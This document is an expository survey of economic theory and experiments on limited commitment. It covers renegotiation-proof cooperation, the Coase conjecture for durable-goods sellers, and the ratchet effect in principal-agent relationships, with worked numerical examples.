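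If the contractor takes the 7 and doesn't do the job, the two parties are on bad terms. While they are on bad terms, the contractor is expected to do the job for nothing if they fail to agree. In return, there is a one-in-three chance that they will be back on good terms in the next period. Being on good terms is worth 3 per period to the contractor, or 15 in total. A one-in-three chance of 15 is worth 5 in the next period and 4 today, which is exactly what the job costs. The contractor is therefore just willing to do it, since refusing would keep them on bad terms.

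The principal gets a free job and has no reason to forgive the contractor. A new agreement would gain nothing, because the job is already getting done. The contractor has good reason to avoid this situation, because taking the money without working saves 4 once but costs 3 in every later period, a loss worth 12 today.

These numbers depend on bargaining power. If the contractor could claim only a tenth of the gains, good terms would be worth 0.6 per period, and losing them would cost only 2.4. The contractor would then take any payment and not work, so the principal would not pay, and both would get nothing. The principal would therefore be better off with less bargaining power. In an ordinary one-off bargain with money, by contrast, bargaining power usually affects only how the parties divide the gains.

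However, Miller and Watson construct a symmetric game in which patient players can reach the efficient outcome with unequal bargaining power but not with equal power.

The assumption that people may behave wastefully while they disagree is realistic, since workers go on strike and firms lock them out. It is harder to know what a particular pair would do, because players in the model always reach agreement, so nobody sees the disagreement on which the terms depend.

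### Fines, price wars and noise

The unpaid job is effectively a fine, since the contractor loses 7 in that period and the principal gains 7, compared with being on good terms. A price war, by contrast, hurts both sides. Suppose two firms can share a profit of 1 in every round, and they respond to cheating by selling at cost for ten rounds. Both firms lose their share of the profit in those rounds, so both would like to end the war early. If the cheat pays the other firm a fine instead, the total profit stays the same and the cheated firm wants to collect it.

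Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study two-player games with finitely many actions, in which each player receives some wealth every period and can give it to the other. If the players are patient and have enough wealth, a strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium exists, meaning a weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium that no other WRP equilibrium improves on for both players at any point. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the players can sustain any efficient division that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Without side-payments, some games have no SRP equilibrium. Miller and Watson place Levin's 2003 work on relational contracts, which rely on a continuing relationship instead of a court, in the same line of research.

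But fines alone can't deter cheating, because players can refuse to pay them. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate and use only fines to deter defection. Either could defect in every round, refuse to pay, and earn at least 3 each time, so neither would stick to an agreement worth less than 3 per round. Together they would need 6, but cooperation produces only 4. The players therefore have to back up the fine with something unpleasant, such as a penance in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects. They also can't rely on a single enormous fine, because their wealth in each period is limited.

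Baliga and Evans consider the objection that offenders might refuse a very lopsided punishment because it seems unfair, even if refusing leaves them worse off. They reply that punishing someone for breaking an agreement they entered voluntarily is not clearly unfair, though this may not persuade the offender.

Fines also require the players to know whom to fine. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, in which demand is uncertain and the firms can monitor each other only through a noisy public signal, such as the market price. A low price might mean that a rival has secretly sold too much or that customers are buying less.

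Suppose that cheating is worth 1 to a firm and raises the chance of a low price from 20% to 60%. To deter cheating, a low price has to cost the firm at least 2.5, because raising the chance of that loss by 40 percentage points cancels the gain of 1. If the price doesn't reveal who cheated, both firms have to lose 2.5 whenever it is low, for instance through a price war. Fines between the firms can't do this, because one firm receives whatever the other pays, and a firm that receives money after a low price has even more reason to cause one. Low prices happen 20% of the time even if nobody cheats, so together the firms lose an average of 1 per round.

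Renegotiation is then a serious problem again. If the threat of a price war works, the firms can infer from a low price that demand was weak, since neither had a reason to cheat. Both would like to skip the price war, but then they would have no deterrent next time.

Noise does less damage when only one side can cheat. Miller and Watson consider a contractor whose effort the principal can't see and whose work sometimes fails even with hard work. A failure can worsen the contractor's future terms and improve the principal's by the same amount. This punishes some contractors who worked hard, but it doesn't reduce the two sides' combined payoff. In general, patient players who can pay each other can still reach the efficient outcome if payments that sum to zero are enough to deter every kind of cheating and past behaviour can shift their bargaining positions.

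Several experiments have studied how people behave under such noise. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) contrasts efficiency with renegotiation-proofness. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell as the noise increased. They were below the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and above it when there was a lot. One reason may be that people forgive more when they can't be sure what happened. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), players used more lenient strategies under noisy monitoring, which reduced the damage from the noise.

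Punishment can also do more harm than good. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had groups contribute to a common good over many rounds and let members pay to punish one another. When members could see contributions accurately, harsher punishments raised average earnings, net of punishment costs. When the information was noisy, access to a standard punishment lowered net earnings, even in the long run.

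### What people say to someone who has cheated them

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) reports the most direct test of whether talking after a betrayal weakens cooperation. In the experiment, 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University played a two-period pricing game. In each period, two players simultaneously chose a low, medium or high price. The table shows how many points a player could earn over the two periods if the other player chose High in the first.

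| First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Choose High (60) | Both choose High (120) | 180 |
| Cheat by choosing Medium (114) | Both choose High (120) | 234 |
| Cheat by choosing Medium (114) | Both choose Medium (90) | 204 |
| Cheat by choosing Medium (114) | Both choose Low (30) | 144 |

The only punishment harsh enough to deter cheating is for both players to choose Low in the second period. Each player is willing to choose Low if the other does, so the threat is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But carrying it out lowers the victim's payoff as much as the cheat's, and both would rather choose High. Rewarding a player who refuses to renegotiate, as in Safronov and Strulovici's theory, can't protect the threat, because 120 is already the most anyone can earn in that period. Renegotiation should therefore eliminate cooperation.

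Players were to play the game 20 times, with a randomly chosen opponent each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten games, and cooperation collapsed. By the tenth, 86% of players chose Low in the first period and only 4% chose High. Cooper and Kühn then divided the sessions into five treatments. In one, players still couldn't communicate. In two others, they could send only messages from a fixed menu before the first period. One menu let them suggest first-period prices, and the other also let them say what should happen in the second period if the other player didn't comply. In the fourth treatment, players could chat freely before the first period. In the fifth, they could also chat before the second, which gave them a chance to renegotiate. Two of the three sessions in the fifth treatment stopped after 16 and 18 games because they reached a two-hour time limit.

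The fixed messages increased cooperation only briefly. With free chat before the first period only, cooperation also declined at first, but it later recovered, and 72% of players chose High in the final game. With chat before both periods, cooperation was higher still and never declined. The difference between the two chat treatments was significant at the 1% level. So being able to talk after cheating strengthened cooperation, contrary to the theory.

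As the theory predicted, players who could talk after a betrayal often agreed not to punish it. When one player had cheated and they could talk about it, at least one of them suggested that both choose High in 89% of the conversations, and both did in 64% of those cases. Among players who had kept their word and been cheated, 65% chose High in the second period, compared with 45% when they couldn't talk after the cheating. From the 16th game onward, the gap widened to 75% against 39%. Most players still kept their agreements, even though this forgiveness made cheating profitable. In the treatment with renegotiation, players who broke an agreement to choose High earned an average of 10 points more than those who kept it in the first two games with chat, and 35 points more by the fifth and sixth.

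Cooper and Kühn think the explanation lies in what players said to each other. Of those who had been cheated, 73% scolded the cheat, often swearing even though the instructions had asked them not to. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Cheats apologised in about 48% of the conversations after cheating and offered excuses in about 45%. Scolding costs the victim no money, so the victim can forgo financial punishment and still punish the cheat. If people dislike scolding strongly enough, it can replace the financial punishment that renegotiation removes.

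The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In the treatment with renegotiation, 56 of the 76 players were never scolded, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49%, and 52% after a scolding, so scolding didn't reform the people who received it. Cooper and Kühn suggest that it deterred the other 56, but the comparison can't establish that. Victims scolded most cheats, so the players who were never scolded would include few cheats even if scolding deterred no one. The second chat might also have helped in other ways. For example, players congratulated or thanked each other in 28% of the conversations after both had cooperated.

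Financial threats mattered more when players could chat only before the first period. Players explicitly threatened to choose Low in 14% of these conversations, compared with less than 2% when they could also chat later. Receiving such a threat reduced the chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. The estimate controls for what both players said and how they had played in the first ten games, so the effect is probably not just due to more cooperative people making threats. Threats became more common over time, which helps explain why cooperation recovered.

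The fixed menu also allowed players to threaten Low, but 90% of their threats were to choose Medium, which still leaves a cheat with 204 points instead of 180. People seem to have worked out effective threats in conversation that they failed to choose from a menu.

Two further experiments suggest that the form of communication matters for renegotiation as well. Cooper and Kühn ran a follow-up in which players could send a fixed message about their intended price after seeing the first-period outcome. Players could not scold each other, and the chance to renegotiate did not change cooperation. In 2010, Andersson and Wengström used a similar game with restricted messages and found that renegotiation reduced cooperation, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

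The stakes in Cooper and Kühn's experiment were small. A player who cheated an honest partner and was forgiven gained 54 points, or about 42 cents at 130 points to the dollar. People may well give up 42 cents to avoid an insult, but a cartel member is unlikely to give up much profit for that reason. Cooper and Kühn also warn that managers might not regard breaking a price agreement as immoral, and might care less about a rival's anger than about their obligations to their own colleagues.

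## Sellers who cannot promise not to cut their price

Players in a repeated game must both agree to drop a punishment, but a seller can cut its price without anyone's agreement, and this freedom can lose it most of its profit. Coase (1972) made this argument in *Durability and Monopoly*, using the example of an imaginary owner of all the land in the United States (retold in McAfee and Wiseman, 2008, *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*). After selling some land at the monopoly price, the owner still has land left and can gain by selling it at a lower price to people who would pay a little less. She can then cut the price again for the next group. Buyers who expect these cuts wait for them, so her future prices compete with her current one. Coase conjectured that if she can change prices quickly enough, even her first price will be close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one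 more unit.

This argument requires a durable good. People who buy bread today come back tomorrow, so a baker is never left with only the customers who refused the earlier price, which would give him a reason to cut it.

### Why more price cuts don't help

Suppose that 60% of buyers value a good at 3 and the rest value it at 1. The good costs nothing to make, and the seller can't tell the buyers apart. If she could commit to a price forever, she would charge 3 and earn 1.8 per buyer in the market, compared with 1 if she charged 1.

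Once the high-value buyers have bought at 3, though, the seller would gain by cutting the price to 1. A high-value buyer who expects this can gain 2 by waiting a period, which is worth 2δ today, so he will pay at most 3 − 2δ now. The seller then earns 0.6(3 − 2δ) + 0.4δ = 1.8 − 0.8δ, which is 1.08 when δ = 0.9 and falls to 1 as δ approaches 1. The more often she can change the price, the closer δ is to 1. At 5% interest a year, δ is about 0.95 if the price can change once a year and 0.9999 if it can change daily.

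The seller could lower the price in more steps, for example by charging 3 − 2δ², then 3 − 2δ, then 1. The extra step raises the price for the earliest buyers by 2δ(1 − δ), but it delays all later revenue by one period, which reduces that revenue's value by a fraction 1 − δ. Both the gain and the loss shrink in proportion to 1 − δ, so more frequent price changes don't make a long series of steps worthwhile. In this example, the seller earns more with a third price only if δ is above 0.75, and never gains from adding a fourth. With δ = 0.9, the three prices are 1.38, 1.2 and 1, and the seller earns 1.092, compared with 1.08 with two prices. As δ approaches 1, all three prices approach 1.

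Refusing to cut the price doesn't work either, because there is always another period in which she could give in. A known closing date would help her a great deal. Suppose the shop closes after two periods. In the last period, the seller charges 3 as long as at least a third of the remaining buyers value the good at 3. She can therefore charge 3 in both periods, with two-thirds of the high-value buyers buying in the first and the rest in the second. This earns 1.2 + 0.6δ, which approaches the full 1.8 as δ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a two-period game cannot exhibit Coase's effect.

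### Whether the lowest valuation is above cost

The example has a "gap" because even the lowest valuation, 1, is above the cost of 0. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved the main theorems for this case. Except in knife-edge cases, there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium path. Prices fall along it until everyone has bought, which takes finitely many periods, and the opening price approaches the lowest valuation as the time between price changes shrinks to zero. The proof works backwards. When few high-value buyers remain, the seller does best by selling to everybody at the lowest valuation, which fixes the last price and therefore the one before it. This result is milder than Coase's conjecture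 because the price falls only to the lowest valuation, not to marginal cost.

In the "no gap" case, valuations run all the way down to cost, so the market never closes and there is no last price to reason back from. Gul and colleagues prove that the opening price still approaches cost as price changes become more frequent, in every stationary equilibrium, where buyers respond only to the current price and not to the seller's past behaviour. Suppose valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1. With commitment, the seller would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25 per buyer. In the stationary equilibrium that Stokey found, the opening price is γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the square root of 1 − δ, and the profit is half of that. At 5% interest, a seller who can change her price every ten weeks opens at 0.091 and earns 0.045. If she can change it daily, she opens at 0.012 and earns 0.006.

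Buyers may, however, take past prices into account. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, prove that in the no-gap case any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit is then possible as offers become frequent. The seller starts near the monopoly price and lowers it very slowly. If she ever cuts it faster, buyers expect the stationary equilibrium from then on, and she can sell only at its low prices.

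Suppose valuations are evenly spread, the price changes every ten weeks, and half the buyers have already bought at about 0.5. Selling to the rest would earn the seller only 0.011 in the stationary equilibrium, against as much as 0.0625 if she could commit to her price, so she has something to lose by cutting it quickly. This threat also has an advantage over a price war between two firms, because it hurts only the seller, and buyers who have just been promised low prices have no reason to forgive her.

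But the theory doesn't predict which of these equilibria will occur. The threat also fails if there is any gap at all, because buyers then have no second equilibrium to switch to.

### What restores the commitment

The oldest remedy is to rent the good out instead of selling it. Bulow proved in 1982 that a monopolist in the no-gap case prefers renting. With δ = 0.9, a good worth 3 forever is worth 0.3 per period, and one worth 1 forever is worth 0.1. A rent of 0.3 brings in 0.18 per period from the high-value users, while a rent of 0.1 brings in only 0.1. The same users return each period, so the seller makes the same choice every time, and her rents are worth 1.8 in total. This assumes she can't recognise individual renters and charge more to those who have shown they value the good highly. As *Dynamic Pricing Experiment* notes, Hart and Tirole found in 1988 that the outcome also depends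 on whether long-term contracts are feasible.

A seller can also offer a most-favoured-customer clause, which promises earlier buyers a refund if the price later falls. After selling to the 60% at 3, she could earn another 0.4 by cutting the price to 1, but would owe 1.2 in refunds. Courts would enforce such a clause, though the parties could still renegotiate it. The seller and her earlier customers are jointly better off if the remaining buyers get the good, so she could pay each customer a little to give up the refund. This might work with five customers, but with five thousand she would struggle to get every signature, and anyone who held out while the others signed would collect a refund of 2.

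Limited capacity also helps the seller, though less obviously. Coase's landowner would need a great many sales agents to sell the whole country in an afternoon. McAfee and Wiseman suppose that the seller has to pay a small amount for capacity and can add more in any period. Near the end, when few buyers remain, extra capacity isn't worth its cost. Buyers can work backwards from this and conclude that she won't expand earlier either, so they expect prices to fall slowly and have less reason to wait. She earns at least 29.8% of the monopoly profit, even if capacity costs almost nothing and the gap between the lowest valuation and her production cost is tiny. If valuations are evenly spread, she earns about 56% in their model. But at 5% interest she then takes more than fifty years to serve the whole market, which is hard to imagine for most products.

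Competition can also help the seller. *One is Almost Enough for Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1987) shows that several sellers of a durable good who cannot commit may together earn almost as much as a single seller who can. The presence of a potential entrant may be enough to produce this result.

Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, study buyers who have an alternative to buying. Suppose a reader can borrow a book from the library instead, which is worth 0.2 to him, and then leaves the market for good. He will pay at most 0.2 less than the book's value to him, so a high-value reader will pay up to 2.8 and a low-value reader up to 0.8. The seller never has a reason to go below 0.8, so a low-value reader can't gain more than 0.2 by waiting. Since he can have 0.2 now, he goes to the library at once. The seller then has nobody to cut the price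 for, so high-value readers have no reason to wait, and she can charge 2.8 in every period. Board and Pycia prove that a constant monopoly price is the only equilibrium.

The argument requires the alternative to be available immediately. Readers waiting for the library's copy to be returned are still potential buyers when the price falls. The argument is also sensitive to each side's uncertainty about the other. In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), each side might be someone who insists on a fixed price. Even when this is very unlikely, the seller's price falls below the lowest outside option or half the lowest valuation, whichever is higher.

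A seller can also regain commitment by selling many different goods to the same buyer. Suppose the buyer values each good at 3 or 1, independently and with the same probabilities as before, so his average valuation is very likely to be close to 2.2. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, shows that the seller can earn almost 2.2 per good, more than she could get by committing to a price for each one separately. If buyers expected her to sell the goods one by one at about 1 each, she could offer the whole collection today for slightly more. Nearly every buyer would accept, because with many goods buyers hardly differ in what they would pay to avoid the wait. This works if the number of goods is large compared with 1/(1 − δ). If she can revise her offers so often that she and the buyer lose almost nothing by waiting, she again earns only 1 per good.

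### A contract that the seller could tear up but doesn't

In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) let the seller write a contract that covers all future periods, but she can replace it at the start of each period without the buyer's consent. They find that her profit can still exceed the lowest valuation by an amount that doesn't vanish as δ approaches 1.

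Suppose she faces a single buyer who values the good at 3 with probability 60% and at 1 otherwise. With these numbers, the contract that Brzustowski and colleagues construct works as follows:

- The buyer tells the contract whether his valuation is 3 or 1. The seller doesn't see the answer.
- If he said 3, he gets the good at once with probability 5/6, at a price of 9/7, or about 1.29. If he said 1, he gets nothing yet.
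- In every later period, if he doesn't have the good, he gets it with probability 2.5(1 − δ)/δ and pays the full valuation that he reported. This probability is about 28% when δ = 0.9.

A high-value buyer has no reason to lie. If he tells the truth, he expects to gain 5/6 × (3 − 9/7) = 10/7 in the first period and nothing afterwards, since he would then pay 3. If he says 1, he eventually gets the good for 1 and gains 2, but the expected delay reduces the value of that gain to 10/7 as well. A low-value buyer who said 3 would risk paying more than the good is worth to him.

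Suppose the first period passes without a sale, and the seller considers a new contract. There is no sale half the time, and the buyer values the good at 3 in only a fifth of those cases. A price of 3 would therefore bring in only 0.6 on average, so a new contract could earn her at most 1, even if she could commit to it.

The old contract is worth more to the seller because the buyer has already reported a high or low value under it. It charges the high-value buyer 3 and the low-value buyer 1, an average of 1.4 per sale. Delay reduces this to 1/δ, which is still more than 1, so she keeps the contract. She can't use the report in a new contract because she never saw it, and a high-value buyer would want another discount before revealing that value again. Both types of buyer get the good at the same rate, so her estimate of the chance of a high-value buyer stays at one in five, and she makes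 the same choice in every later period.

In the first period, the seller sells at a price of 9/7 with probability 1/2. Otherwise she has a contract worth 1/δ in the next period, or 1 today, where δ is the discount factor. Her expected profit is therefore 8/7, or about 1.14, for any δ of at least 5/7. When δ = 0.99, she would earn only 1.01 from ordinary price cuts.

Slow sales are essential here. The chance of a sale in each period falls as periods get shorter, so the buyer waits about as long in calendar time no matter how often the seller can change her mind. After the first period, the seller would like to sell faster, but she could do so only with a new contract.

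This result concerns the seller's best equilibrium, and there may be others in which she does worse. Even in the best one, her profit is well below 1.8. Above all, the contract must hide the buyer's answer from her, perhaps by running as a program on a blockchain. If she could see the answer, she would charge 3 to any buyer who said 3, so no buyer would say 3.

### Selling data instead of goods

The seller of a single good wants to cut her price because her best plan with commitment leaves some buyers unserved. But a seller with several versions of a product may be able to serve everyone at once. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li 2026, first posted in 2025) studies a broker who sells consumer profiles to a producer whose costs the broker doesn't know. A producer with low costs can profitably sell to poorer consumers, so it will pay more for a large set of profiles.

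If the broker can offer a menu of datasets and prices in each period, the only equilibrium outcome is the one he would choose with full commitment. Li assumes conditions under which the best menu serves every kind of producer, so nobody is left to receive a cheaper offer. Li also assumes that trade ends once the producer accepts. But the best menu gives most producers fewer profiles than they could use, and a real broker might come back later and offer the rest. A producer who expected that might choose a smaller dataset at first.

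If the broker can offer only one dataset at one price in each period, he may earn anything between the best single offer's revenue and the full commitment profit, provided both sides are patient. Ausubel and Deneckere's similar result requires buyers' valuations to extend down to the seller's cost, but Li's does not, because extra profiles cost the broker nothing and a high-cost producer can ignore the ones it can't use. A low-cost producer can use them, so it is more inclined to wait if it expects later datasets to include them. The broker can therefore plan generous or meagre later offers without losing anything on the high-cost producers, and buyers' expectations about those offers can serve as a reward or a threat. In a comparison model where quality is costly to provide, the seller lacks this freedom and the extra equilibria disappear.

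### Tests in the laboratory and the bookshop

Most early experiments contradicted Coase's prediction. Fanning and Kloosterman's *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2017) reviews several in which sellers set opening prices above the monopoly level, or raised them when buyers became more patient. Reynolds's *Durable-goods monopoly* (2000) found that sellers set higher opening prices when they had several periods to sell in than when they had one, although buyers did delay buying in the hope of a price cut.

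Fanning and Kloosterman suspected that concerns about fairness were confusing the results, because a seller who resents giving a high-value buyer a bargain may refuse to cut the price. They therefore designed a game in which the hidden information was how much the responder cared about fairness. One player proposed a division of 100 chips. Each time the responder refused, the chips lost 5% of their value and the proposer made a new offer, until one was accepted. Some people will accept nothing less than equal earnings. According to Coase's logic, everyone else should imitate them, and the proposer should offer equal earnings almost at once.

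This is close to what their 236 students did. More than 92% of final divisions were within 10% of equal earnings. Fair offers are common even when the proposer has only one chance, so the results are more telling when chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, who had to give up 75 of them to equalise earnings. Responders then earned 52% more than in a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and proposers earned 28% less. The experiment supports the idea that an informed party can hold out for the terms that the toughest type would get. It is weaker evidence about shops, where buyers have no obvious "fair" price to insist on.

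Evidence from the e-book market points the other way. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes a study by Tabarrok and Groseclose of e-books, which are durable, hard to resell and easy to reprice. They used the prices of public-domain books to estimate marginal cost. Other e-books started well above that level, kept selling for many periods, and sometimes rose in price. Tabarrok thinks that firms can commit to a price, while Groseclose favours Board and Pycia's explanation that readers who don't buy find something else to read. Another possible explanation is that new readers keep arriving. Gul and colleagues describe the absence of new demand as central to their analysis, and a publisher who expects new customers next year has less reason to cut the price for those who haven't bought yet.

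## Principals who use what they learn against those who reveal it

A shop that cuts its price has learned only that some customers refused the old one, but a principal who deals with the same firm or worker every year can learn how productive they are and then demand more. Firms and workers therefore hold back, because good performance now raises their later targets. This is called the ratchet effect.

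Factory managers in planned economies faced this problem. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit produced above target, and the planner sets next year's target halfway between this year's target and this year's output. An extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the lost bonuses are worth 0.82 today, so the manager's net gain from the extra unit is only 0.18.

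Weitzman analysed updating rules of this kind in 1980 but took the rule as given. In 1985, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, let the planner choose a new scheme each period in light of what the firm's performance had revealed. Even a cleverer planner would then keep the ratchet, because using the information is in the planner's interest once it has arrived.

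Piece rates create the same difficulty in private firms. If a worker's daily earnings are unusually high, the employer may cut the rate. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) repeats a report that garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

### What it costs to learn a firm's cost

Suppose a buyer wants a job done now and again later. The job costs the firm either 2 or 6 each time, and only the firm knows which. The buyer values the job at 10 and believes that 60% of firms have the low cost. The buyer sets a new price each time, and the firm can always refuse. Here δ is the weight of the whole future relative to today, so it can exceed 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, for instance, the next three years have a combined weight of 2.44.

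The buyer might look for a price that only a low-cost firm accepts. A firm that accepts it gets a price of 2 from then on and makes no further profit. A firm that refuses appears to have the high cost and gets a price of 6 later, so a low-cost firm can make 4δ by refusing. It therefore accepts only if today's price is at least 2 + 4δ.

If δ is 0.5, that price is 4. High-cost firms refuse it, so the buyer learns which firms have low costs. Once δ exceeds 1, the price is above 6 and high-cost firms accept it too, so the buyer pays a high price without learning anything about a firm's costs. A high-cost firm makes a profit once, then leaves when the buyer offers 2.

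When δ is above 1, the buyer does best to pay everyone 6 today and offer 2 later. (Paying slightly more than 6 ensures that a low-cost firm can't pass for a high-cost one by refusing, since a high-cost firm would have accepted.) The buyer's expected profit is then 4 + 4.8δ. When δ is below 1, separating the firms is better and earns 4.8 + 4δ. A buyer who could commit would offer 2 every time and earn 4.8 + 4.8δ, so the lack of commitment costs 0.8δ or 0.8, whichever is smaller.

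The buyer can't stick to a price of 2 because a refusal suggests that the firm's cost is 6, and both would then gain from trading at 6. The same temptation leads Coase's seller to cut her price, but the buyer here also exploits the firms that accepted.

Lazear argued in 1986 that employers could overcome the ratchet effect without losing efficiency by paying piece rates high enough up front to outweigh the later loss, if workers don't mind risk. According to *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020), Gibbons showed a year later that this argument tacitly assumed long-term commitment. Without it, the employer can't get efficient effort from the more productive workers.

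Hart and Tirole's 1988 analysis of renting follows the same logic. Suppose that the monopolist who rents out her good in the previous section can now recognise individual renters. The good is still worth 0.3 or 0.1 per period to them, and the discount factor is 0.9. A high-value renter who agrees to more than 0.1 will pay 0.3 in every later period, while one who refuses will pay 0.1. With one period left after this one, refusing saves him 0.18 in later rent, after discounting, so she can charge him 0.12 and still learn his type. With two periods left, refusing saves him 0.34, which is more than the good is worth to him this period, so no positive rent would persuade him to reveal his type. Hart and Tirole found that over a long horizon the monopolist therefore charges the low rent until close to the end. Renting to people she can recognise leaves her no better off than selling the good at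 the low price.

### Firms that differ only slightly

When firms have one of two possible costs, the buyer can still tell low-cost firms from high-cost ones by the contracts they choose, if the future matters little. Laffont and Tirole proved that this is impossible when costs can take any value in a range, whatever scheme the buyer uses at the start.

In their model, a regulator pays a firm its cost plus a reward. The cost equals the firm's inefficiency, which only the firm knows, minus its effort. The regulator sees the cost but neither of its components. After seeing the first-period cost, it sets a new scheme for the second period.

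Suppose that effort e costs the manager e²/2, and that the reward falls by 1 for each unit of the firm's cost. Every firm then chooses an effort of 1, so the regulator can infer its inefficiency exactly from its cost. In the second period, the regulator demands an effort of 1 again and pays 0.5, just enough to compensate the manager for it.

Suppose a firm lets its first-period cost rise by 0.1. It loses 0.1 of its reward but saves 0.095 in effort, so it is only 0.005 worse off. The regulator concludes that the firm is less efficient than it is and sets an easier cost target for the second period, which the firm can meet with an effort of 0.9, saving another 0.095. The firm therefore gains from slacking if the second period has a weight above about 0.05. A less patient firm would still gain from a smaller deception, since halving the deception cuts the loss by three-quarters but the gain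 by only about half.

The regulator could discourage slacking by rewarding cost savings more generously, but the reward for a further saving would have to exceed the cost of the effort by some margin. A slightly less efficient firm would then work extra hard, collect the reward, and quit before the regulator could hold it to a target it can't profitably meet. To prevent this, the reward must not exceed the cost of effort at all, so no scheme can meet both requirements.

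Laffont and Tirole point out that the firm's right to quit distinguishes their result from ordinary signalling models. In those models, a player loses about as much from being mistaken for a slightly worse type as it gains from being mistaken for a slightly better one, and the two effects can balance. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm that the regulator overestimates loses nothing, because it leaves. Separation is possible in a 1987 paper they cite, where Baron and Besanko assume that the firm is committed to stay and the regulator has to treat it fairly.

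Without such protection, the regulator has to treat groups of firms alike. If it divides firms into ordered groups, each with its own cost target, neighbouring targets must be a minimum distance apart. With the effort costs above and δ = 0.9, that distance is 0.9, almost as much as the entire saving from an efficient level of effort. When firms differ little, there is hardly room for a second group. Laffont and Tirole show that the regulator must then either set nearly all firms the same target or use a very complicated arrangement in which firms of widely different efficiency still choose the same cost. They could not prove that a single target is best.

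A single target doesn't necessarily lower average effort. In the example with evenly spread inefficiency and quadratic effort costs, average first-period effort is the same as under commitment. But that effort is misallocated, because efficient firms meet the target easily while the least efficient have to work harder than is worthwhile.

If the regulator could commit, it would offer the one-period scheme twice. It would learn each firm's efficiency in the first period and ignore that information in the second. Governments find this hard to promise, because an administration can't bind its successors.

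Longer relationships make people more reluctant to reveal themselves, as the buyer's example suggests. Gerardi and Maestri (2020) studied a firm that can offer a worker only short-term contracts in a relationship that may last forever. As both become very patient, the firm offers the same undemanding contract forever if the worker is unlikely to be productive, and it never learns whether the worker is. If the worker is likely to be productive, the firm dismisses an unproductive one at the start. This works because dismissal is final, so a productive worker who pretends to be unproductive loses the job instead of getting easier terms.

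### Why the principal can't just ask

Economists usually analyse hidden information with the revelation principle, which says that they need to study only mechanisms in which people report truthfully. Any lie a person would have told can be built into the mechanism's rules. Suppose a firm whose cost is 2 would have behaved as though its cost were 6. A new mechanism can require the firm to report its cost and, if it reports 2, treat it exactly as the old one treated a firm that claimed 6. The firm has no reason to lie, and the outcome is unchanged.

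This argument fails if the principal can act on the answer later. The buyer with δ = 2 pays every firm 6 today and offers 2 afterwards. If all firms first stated their true costs, the buyer would later pay the high-cost ones 6 instead of offering them 2, so low-cost firms would want to claim high costs. Asking for the truth changes what the buyer does next, so it can't reproduce the original outcome.

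In 2001, Bester and Strausz showed that part of the revelation principle still holds when a principal deals with one contractor and can commit to only part of the outcome. The principal can reach any of the best attainable outcomes by asking the contractor for his type. Telling the truth is one of the contractor's best answers, but he may have to lie some of the time. These lies keep the principal uncertain, which limits how far the principal can exploit an honest answer.

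In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018, published 2022) restore truthful reporting by separating what the contractor reports from what the principal learns. The contractor reports privately to the mechanism, which gives the principal only as much information as the design allows, so the contractor can always be honest. The principal chooses the outcome and the amount of information together, subject to the usual conditions that the contractor wants to take part and tell the truth. The principal's later actions must also be the ones the principal would want to take given that information.

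The method covers any number of periods, including infinitely many, but it doesn't give the principal any new power to commit. Doval and Skreta (2019) applied it to Coase's problem in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* and found that the seller can do no better than post a price in each period. The smart contract in the previous section did better because it kept binding the seller in later periods unless she replaced it, while Doval and Skreta's seller chooses a new mechanism each period.

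### When the principal's reliability is a secret

A principal who can keep a promise wants the other side to know it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks what happens if only the principal knows how strongly she will be tempted to break a contract.

In Li's main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate r. The investor chooses an amount i to lend, which costs him i + i²/2, and the borrower gains 2i from the money. She then either repays i(1 + r) or defaults, in which case a court gives the investor everything she owns. An investor who is sure of repayment lends i = r. The borrower would most like to offer 50%, but she would then owe 0.75 and default if she owned less. A borrower known to own only 0.1 can credibly offer at most 9.2% and earns 0.083, while one known to own 0.4 can offer 31% and earns 0.21.

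Now suppose 80% of borrowers own 0.4, the rest own 0.1, and the investor can't tell them apart. In one equilibrium, all borrowers offer 50% and the investor lends 0.2. The strong borrowers repay and earn 0.1, while the weak ones default and earn 0.3. Everyone, including the investor, does better than if all borrowers offered 9.2%.

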